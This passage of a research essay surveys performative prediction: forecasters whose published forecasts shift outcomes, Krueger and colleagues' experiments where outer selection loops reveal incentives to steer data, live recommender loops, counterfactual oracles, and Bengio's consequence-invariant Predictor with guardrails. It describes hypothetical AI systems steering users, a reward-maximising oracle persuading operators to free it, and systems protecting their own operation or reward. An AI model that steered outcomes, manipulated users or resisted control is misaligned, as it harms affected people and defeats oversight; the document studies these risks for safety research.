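Oesterheld and colleagues proved a version of this bound for any number of outcomes. Under the Brier score, the distance between the best report and the truth is at most L times the report's distance from a uniform forecast, where L is the strength of the influence. If L is below 1, the report's distance from the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − L) times that bound. The coin reaches both bounds exactly. In their yes-or-no simulations, the worst cases also reached the bounds for any influence up to 0.5. With five outcomes, a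 bound based on the influence alone exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average, although the average error was only 0.10. Including the report's distance from uniform cut the excess to 0.06, but that version can be calculated only after the forecaster has reported.

The formula for the misreport also explains how a scoring rule for yes-or-no events can keep the error small, and why that rule penalizes errors so unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, for which G′/G″ equals 1/K at every forecast. With an influence of 0.2 and K = 20, the error at such an optimum is one percentage point. But the penalty for a small error is proportional to G″, which grows like e^(20f), so the rule penalizes the same small error 28 times as heavily near ⅔ as near ½.

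A reward-seeking forecaster can make only a small error and still greatly change the chance of the event it predicts. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' constructions, an event has a 2.4% chance if the forecast is zero. The chance rises by 0.97 points per point of forecast until it levels off at 80%. The only correct forecast is 80%, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. A forecast of zero is wrong by 2.4 points but has a loss of only 0.024. The reward-seeking forecaster therefore predicts zero, which makes the event's chance 2.4% instead of 80%.

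In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the newspaper's bank-run forecast, three forecasts are correct: 10%, 60% and 90%. Refitting ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 10% and 90% but 0.24 at 60%, so the score rewards a forecaster for avoiding 60% even if every report has to be correct. The score ignores a run's effect on savers, and without the correctness requirement the best forecast is a 100% chance of a run. That forecast leads to a run 94.6% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.054, against 0.081 for a forecast of no run.

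### When the world has a memory

All of these are one-step problems. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) added memory, in what the literature calls stateful performative prediction. As Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution:

Qₜ = Tr(θₜ, Qₜ₋₁)

The transition map Tr determines the next data distribution from the current one and the released model. For example, loan applicants may be able to improve their finances only a little each month, so each release changes the starting point for the next. The current distribution therefore acts as the state, and the problem becomes a multi-step Markov decision process instead of a series of separate bandit problems.

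Brown, Hod and Kalemaj still look for a single model to keep in place. In their version, a distribution and a model are stable together when the distribution has stopped changing under the model and the model is the best fit to that distribution. The optimal model has the lowest loss on the distribution it eventually leads to. A reinforcement-learning agent can also release a poor model now to reach conditions in which later models do well.

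Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out what such an agent would do in a simple case. An operator repeatedly forecasts a yes-or-no event and minimises the discounted sum of squared errors. The event's probability depends linearly on the last forecast, its own previous value and a long-run average. The paper classifies this problem as reinforcement learning under partial observability because the state is the true probability, which the operator may not know.

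In one version, the operator updates forecasts faster than people react, as a traffic app might, so each forecast affects the next event but not the one it predicts. Suppose the event normally has a 70% chance, and a forecast moves the next day's chance 30% of the way from 70% towards the forecast. If only one day counts, the best forecast is the correct one, 70%. If two days count and γ = 0.9, the best first forecast is 75.9%. It adds 0.0035 to the first day's loss but raises the next day's chance to 71.8%, which reduces that day's loss by 0.0074, or 0.0066 after discounting. The best second forecast is the correct one, 71.8%, because no later day counts.

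Tsoy and colleagues show that if the process never ends, the optimal forecasts stay biased permanently, whereas forecasts refitted to the latest data end up unbiased. When strong influence pushes events towards the forecast, the optimal policy drives the probability to one extreme or the other, depending on where it started. When strong influence pushes events away from the forecast and updates are rapid, the optimal forecasts alternate between extremes, making traffic, for example, swing between two roads.

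When events move against the forecast, though, the optimal policy shifts them less from their usual rate than refitting does.

### When the rules respond to the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies a reinforcement-learning agent whose policy changes the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. For instance, pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently once self-driving cars are common. Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted return of policy π in the environment that results from deploying π′. A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π, π), while a stable policy πₛ maximises V(π, πₛ) over π, with the environment held fixed at the one πₛ produces.

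Their smallest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Taking a more often therefore raises the reward for b. With ε = 0.2, the best policy has θ = 0.25 and an average reward of 0.525 per step. But at that θ the reward is 0.55 for b and 0.45 for a, so an agent that treats the environment as fixed switches to b altogether. Both rewards are then 0.50, which gives the agent no reason to switch back.

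This agent uses reinforcement learning in every round but still ends up at the stable policy. It gets credit for moving between states, but not for changing the rules that govern those moves. The same split between learning and steering therefore reappears at the level of those rules.

Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated policy optimisation converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly enough and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the proof requires a penalty coefficient above about two million. An agent that earns at most 1 per step can collect a discounted total of no more than 10, so with a penalty that large, the reward would have almost no effect on which policy is chosen.

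### Whether the learner solves the problem

A critic can accept both reductions and still object that they describe the forecaster's situation, not its behaviour. In the coin example, refitting moves the forecast away from the optimum even if it starts there. If being describable as reinforcement learning were enough to make a forecaster an agent, every retrained forecaster that affects its data would count as one, including those whose training never rewards influence.

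The objection is right that deployment alone doesn't make a forecaster a reinforcement-learning agent, but a forecaster can still learn to solve the reinforcement-learning problem. Tsoy and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning algorithm a one-step version of their task without telling it how strongly forecasts affected the event. The event's usual chance was 70%, the influence was 0.15, and the algorithm saw 100 outcomes per step. After some exploration, it settled close to the theoretical optimum, which is to forecast 74.3% for an event that then happens 70.6% of the time. This learner tried different forecasts and was scored on events those forecasts had influenced.

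Credit is still of little use if the reward for influence is too faint to detect. On the coin, the optimal forecast lowers the loss, compared with the honest one, by

μ²ε² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)²)

When the influence ε is small, the gain shrinks with the square of ε. Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.02 cuts the gain by a factor of 240, to 0.000017. A learner that simply compared the live scores of the two forecasts would then need about 940 million flips under each to detect the difference at two standard errors, up from 29,000.

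A learner that estimated people's reactions would need far fewer flips. It could detect the weaker influence by comparing how often heads comes up at θ = 0.20 and θ = 0.25, using about 1.7 million flips at each setting, and then calculate the optimum from the formula. A forecaster with a good model of how people respond could therefore exploit an influence that trial and error would miss, provided its training gave it credit for doing so.

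## The view that the training procedure decides

Changing the training procedure can change whether a forecaster gets credit for its influence, even if the loss stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with simple learners that behaved as intended until the researchers added an outer loop, a second process that selects or tunes models by their results. On this view, whether training will favour influence depends on the whole procedure, including steps that engineers may not think of as training, so nobody can tell from the loss function alone or from the forecaster's effect on the world.

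Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. A news site that runs inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, which changes who visits (covariate shift). It may also make the remaining readers fonder of such articles, which changes what a given reader clicks on (concept shift). Either change can make clicks easier to predict. Such shifts are sometimes welcome. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.

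### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if not. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

On the coin with ε = 0.2, the forecaster has an incentive to forecast 0.833 instead of 0.75 regardless of how it is trained. Repeated refitting hides this incentive and Q-learning on live flips reveals it, though a Q-learner with too few flips may not pursue it. So "revealed" describes the objective that a procedure improves, and "pursued" describes what the trained system does. The definition of "pursued" is loose because it also covers a model that forecasts 0.833 by accident.

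Machine learning developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better if it memorised the test questions, so developers keep those questions out of training. Training on old records similarly hides the incentive to influence outcomes. Krueger and colleagues warn that engineers may not know what is hiding the incentive and may reveal it by changing something that looks harmless.

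They also distinguish hiding an incentive to change people's preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. The added incentive would reward a recommender for preventing readers from changing their minds, even in response to good arguments.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

A large model may fail to exploit its influence because the task was too hard or the training too short. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In both, the learner can accept a worse score now to get a better one at the next step, and it passes the test if it doesn't.

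In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, so at any single step the best prediction is zero for both. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² in one hidden state (the noisy state) and zero in the other. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next step is in the zero-variance state; otherwise it is in the noisy state.

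A learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 1 + σ² per step, with 1 from y₂ and σ² from y₁. Always predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ raises the loss on y₂ to about 1.25 but reduces the loss on y₁ to zero. Steering therefore lowers the long-run loss if σ² is above 0.25. With σ² = 1, the loss falls from 2 to about 1.25.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, without observing what it did before, and receives this reward:

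| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating at the present step but lowers the next reward by 1, so constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −½. Cooperation is the undesired result because it gives up reward now to improve later conditions. The learner trains with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, and a discount factor of zero, so it should learn to defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

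### Adding population-based training

Population-based training tunes a group of learners while they train. The learners train separately for T steps, called the interval. The outer loop then compares their scores and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, copying both parameters and settings, such as the learning rate. It makes small random changes to every learner's settings before the next interval begins. In both tests, the score was the loss or reward on only the last step of the interval.

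The learners almost always passed without this outer loop but often failed with it, although the loss, the rewards and the discount factor were the same. Failures were more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more failures in large populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that happens to steer and can then be copied.

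Population-based training has more control over the result than most outer loops because it copies parameters. A search that only chooses learning rates can influence a model's parameters indirectly, but it can't select and copy a particular model that has started to steer.

### Why selection favoured influence

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer time horizon than the learners it selects. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post that cites the experiments, describes 100 stamp-collecting models that gradient descent updates every 10 days.

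Every 50 days, an outer loop copies the 50 best-performing models over the 50 worst. An action that improves performance 30 days later gets no credit in the ordinary updates, but it makes the model less likely to be overwritten.

Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one, as the explanation predicts.

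Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when T was one, so a longer horizon can't be the whole story. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation between a learner's present policy and its previous action. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability c. Its expected reward is

(chance that it cooperated last time) − c/2 − ½

An ordinary update with a discount factor of zero takes the last action as given, so raising c only lowers the reward. But the last action came from nearly the same policy. For a learner whose policy is steady, the chance that it cooperated last time is also c, and its average reward is

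c − c/2 − ½ = (c − 1)/2

which rises with c. When the outer loop compares learners, the more cooperative ones therefore tend to score higher, even on a single step. The two gradients of performative risk differ in the same way.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defection, it earns ½ at first, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. One step later, the copy earns ½ but the original earns −½, because it is playing against its own earlier defection. The outer loop overwrites the original with the copy, which changes nothing because both defect. If we follow the reward table further, both defectors earn −½ while the cooperators earn 0, and within a few rounds copies of cooperators replace them both.

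### Q-learning without an outer loop

A similar correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of zero and a 10% exploration rate. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

The learner keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. If its previous actions had been evenly split, defection would average 0 and cooperation −½, and it would defect. But it usually repeats its last action, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −½. An occasional defection in a cooperative stretch earns ½, which can raise the average for defection enough to make the learner switch. Repeated defection then lowers that average until the learner returns to cooperating.

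In the cooperative runs, both reward averages stayed near −0.07. By the formula above, that corresponds to cooperating 86% of the time, which fits the observed range.

The result depended on an artificial start, in which Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one invented memory of defecting and earning −½ and set its previous action to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always learned to defect. With it, the learner ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, including the three already mentioned, and kept doing so when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. So a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore its influence, but this failure was hard to produce.

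In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues offer some theory for such cases, although they don't discuss these experiments. They study environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. If a Q-learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually stops exploring, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one that uses only the best actions available given how the environment responds to that policy. Ratifiability closely resembles performative stability.

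One of Bell and colleagues' examples has the same average rewards as the prisoner's dilemma test after its rewards are divided by 10 and reduced by 1. Its only ratifiable policy is equivalent to constant defection. A Q-learner therefore can't settle on cooperation, though Bell and colleagues show that in some problems learners never settle on any policy. The cooperative runs are consistent with this, since the two averages stayed close together and the learner never settled on either action. The comparison is not exact, because Krueger and colleagues' learner never stopped exploring.

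### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulation closer to a real forecasting task, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click on, and the site puts an article drawn from those predictions at the top. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and seeing it always increases their interest in similar articles.

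The network was trained by ordinary supervised learning. In one half of the comparison, an outer loop also copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps. Over 20 runs with matched random seeds, this selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the audience.

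A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it shows them articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change only above 60% accuracy, and with less change at low accuracy. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This is plausible but not certain. The comparison pools all time steps, and change builds up over time, so some of the difference may reflect how long each recommender had been running when it reached a given accuracy.

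The simulation guarantees that recommendations change readers, so we can't use it to measure how much real recommenders change them. Its results also held only when the initial mix of readers was nearly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed hiding the incentive again through context swapping, which moves learners among parallel copies of the environment. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner visits the same copy twice before the next round. A learner that improves its environment therefore passes the benefit to the next learner in that copy, with which it competes for selection.

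With context swapping, the first term of the expected reward in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the action of the learner that previously occupied the environment, so a learner's own cooperation only lowers its score. Swapping reduced steering to near the baseline in both tests, and no Q-learning runs remained mostly cooperative. Some cooperation persisted, mainly in a population of ten learners swapped at every step, where learners cooperated up to 20% of the time.

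Rotating recommenders among copies of the news simulation had no significant effect on how much those subject to selection changed their readers, and it made learning harder for those that were not. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies growing different from one another, so that a good recommendation in one was a poor one in another. A bank that rotated credit models among regions could face the same difficulty, and its regions would also have to be separate enough that a model's effects in one didn't reach the others.

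### How far the toy results reach

The tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the influence they test is strong, takes effect after one step and is very easy for the learner to exploit. A bank's model would have to find a much weaker effect among many other ways of improving its score. Treutlein and Hudson cite the work as evidence that a stop-gradient can be circumvented, but they did not repeat the experiments.

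The tests are also hard to apply to models that are already trained. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by one of the paper's authors, points out that the tests evaluate learning algorithms. A language model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma might only be imitating people in its training data, and the result could depend on how the prompt describes the goal.

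### Outer loops on live systems

Companies now run outer loops that score models on people those models have influenced. The clearest examples are recommenders, which predict what users will watch or click on but also choose what to show them. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at YouTube. A language-model agent proposes changes to the video-ranking model and tests them on stored data. A second agent picks the most promising versions, tests them on live traffic and records the results, which inform the next proposals. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics.

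Wang and colleagues write the outer objective as

Φ* = argmax M(θ*(Φ))

where Φ is a configuration of the model and its training, θ*(Φ) is the model that training produces from it, and M is a measure of long-term user satisfaction after deployment. The objective doesn't hold users fixed. If a configuration raises M by changing what users want, it gets the same credit as one that serves their existing wants better.

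This outer loop can also detect small effects. In one case the agents spent two weeks tuning four settings of the ranking model's reward, using live results alone. The main site-wide metric rose by 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.08%. An influence too weak to show up in thousands of coin flips could therefore affect which version is selected on a platform with billions of users.

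Unlike the experiments, the YouTube case involves a ranking model that already uses reinforcement learning, so the outer loop did not turn a pure predictor into an agent. The agents also have less direct control because they select configurations, not copies of trained parameters. The reported gains could come from better recommendations, changes in users, or both.

Other recommender systems have similar loops. *CORAL* (2026) describes one that applies a new configuration to a live video service every few days without human approval. The system uses the results of an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions, in its next decision. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports rounds of tests on 10% of production traffic. In *AgentX* (2026), delayed A/B results serve as the reward signal, but each deployment must first pass human review.

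A 2021 blog post, *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning*, argues that any model a company repeatedly deploys and retrains is part of a loose reinforcement-learning system. This claim is too broad for deciding whether training rewards a model for its influence, because refitting alone does not reward influence, while choosing between versions by their live results does.

### How much credit an A/B test gives

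An ordinary A/B test may credit a version with only part of its influence, because the competing versions often train on shared data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this in a large recommender. A new version promoted recent content in some countries, while others kept the old version. Among the countries that kept the old version, users engaged more with the promoted content where viewing had overlapped more with viewing in the countries that got the new one. The old version had apparently learned from data that the new version generated.

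Sharing data can even make a test favour the worse version. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses a learner that always picks the option with the best record so far. On its own, this learner can get stuck on a poor option, and its losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with a learner that explores, it benefits from the exploration without taking the losses that exploring brings, so the test wrongly favours it.

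As in context swapping, part of the benefit of one version's actions goes to its competitor. Sharing training data spreads what a version learns, but the protection is incomplete because a user whose tastes a version has changed usually stays in its group, so that version keeps the credit.

Methods that make these tests more accurate can also strengthen the incentive. Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should measure the feedback between an algorithm and its own data while suppressing feedback between competitors. One of their designs trains each version only on data from its own users. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the shared data but weights each record by the estimated probability that it came from a given version. Both designs better estimate what would happen if the company deployed one version to everyone, including that version's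 effects on its own data.

A switchback test, in which all users alternate between versions, has the opposite weakness. Li and colleagues give the example of a shopper who sees a product under one version and buys it under the next, so it is unclear which version to credit. This makes it harder to find the better version, but it also weakens the reward for influencing users whose later behaviour will count towards the other version's score.

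## The view that a forecaster can be trained to have no stake in outcomes

If the training procedure determines whether a forecaster gets credit for its influence, developers could try to design one that never gives such credit. The most developed attempt comes from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster they call disinterested because nothing in its training gives it a stake in what its forecasts cause. They argue that it could predict plans, deception and the effects of its own forecasts without becoming an agent. Part of the idea comes from an older design in which a forecast is scored only if nobody reads it.

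### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, wanted useful answers from an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle maximises reward, has unlimited intelligence and can find some answer that would persuade its users to set it free.

Their counterfactual oracle relies on random erasure. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit. Occasionally an erasure hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule S. In all other cases the operators first shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. The reward is

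R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because no answer with readers earns anything. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a causal diagram: the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

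The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. For the coin it would forecast 0.70, and publishing that forecast would make heads come up 74% of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error went to zero on unread forecasts but not on those people read. A company that would have made 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true when published (the fixed point), but the oracle cannot find it because it never learns from forecasts that people read. By the same formula, its mean squared error on published forecasts levels off at about 19, a typical miss of more than 4.

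Sometimes the useful forecast is one that assumes nobody will read it. For example, a hospital may want to know which patients would come back if they got no follow-up care. To train the oracle, the hospital would have to hide some scores from its doctors. It also couldn't ask a second oracle for the hidden answers, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. The hospital then wouldn't have to hide real patients' scores, but the answers would be only as good as that model.

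### The Predictor and its fixed dataset

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a reward-seeking system and remove its reason to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues want a training process that is unlikely to produce a reward-seeker at all. Their programme, Scientist AI, builds on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which traces unwanted agency to two common training methods, reward maximisation and imitation. Reward maximisation can teach a system to protect whatever helps it earn more reward, including its own continued operation. In the extreme case, the system takes control of the computer memory that holds the reward. A model trained by imitation learns to continue text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, and it may learn to act on those goals too.

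In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

At its centre is the Predictor, Q. Given a question y and a context x, it returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

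Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is the prior, a broad set of starting probabilities that might favour simpler explanations. Dₙ is a dataset of n observations, and Pₙ is the prior updated on those observations. Training lowers a loss J(Q), which is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. Because the dataset stays fixed during training, no published forecast can change the right answer to a question.

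To avoid imitation, developers would rewrite each source as a record of who said what. If a loan applicant claims an income of $60,000, the dataset records that the applicant made this claim on a certain date, which is true even if the figure is false. The Predictor treats the actual income as an unobserved variable and estimates it from all the evidence. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might account for the records, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. The Predictor starts from random weights instead of an existing language model and keeps no memory between questions.

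### Training without regard to consequences

Bengio and colleagues do not allow the loss, the updates or the choice between saved versions to reward or penalise a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. The rule also covers predicted consequences, so developers may not simulate borrowers' reactions and favour the forecasts with the best simulated results. Training can still penalise the Predictor for misjudging what will happen.

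They call this consequence-invariant training and also give it a formal definition. Imagine shuffling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the Predictor with its questions relabelled to match. Training is consequence-invariant if each update is exactly as likely after the shuffle as before:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where ν gives the probability of an update. A procedure that favoured one future over an equally probable one would break this symmetry.

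In one example, a number z moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast lies between ¼ and ¾. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct once published, so a forecaster could drive z towards 5 by forecasting ¾ below 5 and ¼ above it. A consequence-invariant Predictor could not do this, because it has to treat the two directions alike. If it forecasts ¾ at z = 3, it must forecast ¼ at z = −3, but the strategy for reaching 5 needs ¾ at both.

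Bengio and colleagues note that steering towards zero remains possible, since zero is its own mirror image. The mirror symmetry also allows a forecast of ¾ whenever z is positive and ¼ whenever it is negative. Those forecasts make each step easier to predict than a forecast of ½ does, with an expected squared loss of 0.1875 instead of 0.25. Protection against that kind of steering has to come from the plain rule against rewarding consequences. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the plain rule and the formal one to future work, and concede that the formal rule is hard to verify from a system's answers.

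### Forecasts as interventions

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the Predictor is meant to predict the effect of its own forecasts. The design treats publication as an intervention, an action that sets a variable from outside. In the expression

Q(y | x, do(publish q))

"do" marks the intervention, and the whole is the probability of y if the system publishes the forecast q. For the coin, an accurate Predictor would answer 0.74 for q = 0.70, 0.75 for q = 0.75 and 0.767 for q = 0.833. The code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication:

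q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

It would publish 0.75 for the coin and 10.5 for the company. If there are several such forecasts, the scaffold chooses among them using explicit, audited criteria, which raises further problems. If there are none, as in the Covid-19 example, it can publish the forecast that comes closest.

The Predictor learns nothing from these effects during the run. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to ensure this, which is to split the loss in two:

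J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here sg is a stop-gradient. The first part fits the Predictor's beliefs about how the world works to the records. The second part trains forecasts of the future to agree with those beliefs, and the stop-gradient keeps this training from changing the beliefs. Ordinary retraining has this barrier by default, but the Predictor will have something like a formula for people's reactions, so developers have to add the barrier deliberately.

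The fixed dataset contains no record of how people react to this Predictor, so the Predictor has to infer their reactions from earlier forecasts and from small staged cases that developers add to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. If the Predictor gets the reactions wrong, the scaffold will publish inaccurate forecasts, but training still won't have rewarded steering.

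### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if training never rewards harmful consequences, it might still produce a harmful Predictor by chance, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of that. The developers specify a harmful event H, and a guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimates, would raise the log-odds of H by a set amount compared with giving no answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers together still raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit. A dangerous Predictor would usually have to underestimate the harm its answers cause to get past the guardrail.

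The theorem says that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If no band has more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies this fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor is directly computable in practice.

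The theorem holds because the dangerous fraction of each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. It therefore depends mainly on the assumption that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors. Formally, C_bad only needs to be finite, but the bound is trivial if the product reaches 1. Consequence-invariant training makes a small C_bad plausible, though the proof doesn't use it. Without a signal about consequences, training could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as a good fit to the data.

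Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, because a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors. They concede in an appendix that harmful Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss barely changes.

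Experiments could refute a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it. Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can use a weaker result, which says that the system ends up safe if training converges to the posterior Pₙ and Pₙ itself is safe behind the guardrail. Pₙ may not be safe, because answers that are acceptable one by one can add up to a large effect, and Pₙ may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. The theorem also measures harm by Pₙ rather than by actual outcomes.

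For a forecaster like the bank's, the training rule matters more than the bound. Overstating the coin's chance of heads by seven points is one small error that needs no coordination, so the argument for rarity doesn't cover it, but the rule against rewarding consequences does.

### Inner goals, saved versions and surrounding code

One objection is that a network trained only to predict might still develop an inner optimiser, a learned process that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to sustain a coordinated pattern of errors. The loss penalises errors, and the bound is supposed to make dangerous patterns of errors rare. They admit that a network may hold beliefs it never states, so checking its stated explanations isn't enough.

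This reply brings the argument back to C_bad. Planning is useful for predicting people who plan, so training may well favour networks that contain planning machinery. If such networks were also more likely to be dangerous, danger and good fit would be systematically linked. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing networks with similar losses to see whether the features training responds to, such as gradient size, predict which networks are dangerous. A strong link would be evidence against a small C_bad.

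A team that chooses between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by comparing their errors after deployment recreates the outer loop in which Krueger and colleagues found steering. Bengio and colleagues forbid this and allow comparisons only on fixed data. Their rule is clear but hard for a business to follow, because managers often care most about live results.

The surrounding code can also supply the agency that the Predictor lacks. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that plans to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt a service or open a new security hole, and the system compares these estimates with safety thresholds before it acts. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent, but reply that its goals are then in code that people can inspect rather than in learned weights.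 Their argument does not cover the safety of such agentic scaffolds.

In the coin example, the published forecast depends on that code. The Predictor's answers for q = 0.75 and q = 0.833 are enough to calculate the expected loss of each forecast. A scaffold that selects a consistent forecast publishes 0.75, while one that selects the forecast with the lowest loss publishes 0.833, even though the Predictor is the same and honest in both cases. Auditing the Predictor's training would not reveal this difference, but auditing the scaffold should, because 0.833 fails the consistency condition.

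### When later datasets include the effects of earlier forecasts

A bank needs a Predictor that learns about new borrowers, so Bengio and colleagues allow people to record the consequences of deployment and add them to a larger dataset for another training run. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that consequence-invariant training has no loop in which deployed outputs generate gradients or deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors. These two statements are in tension across several runs, because the effects of the first Predictor's forecasts enter the second Predictor's training, though as evidence and not as a reward.

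Treating outcomes influenced by earlier forecasts as evidence can work well. Suppose the first dataset contains only coin flips from before anyone published a forecast, so the system publishes 0.70. Ordinary refitting would then approach 0.75 over several rounds. If the second dataset also records that the forecast was 0.70, the Predictor can compare flips with and without that forecast. Assuming a linear response, it can estimate the strength of the influence, and the scaffold can publish about 0.75 without the intermediate rounds. Roughly 1,000 flips in each condition would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. This process does not reward the first Predictor for influencing the coin.

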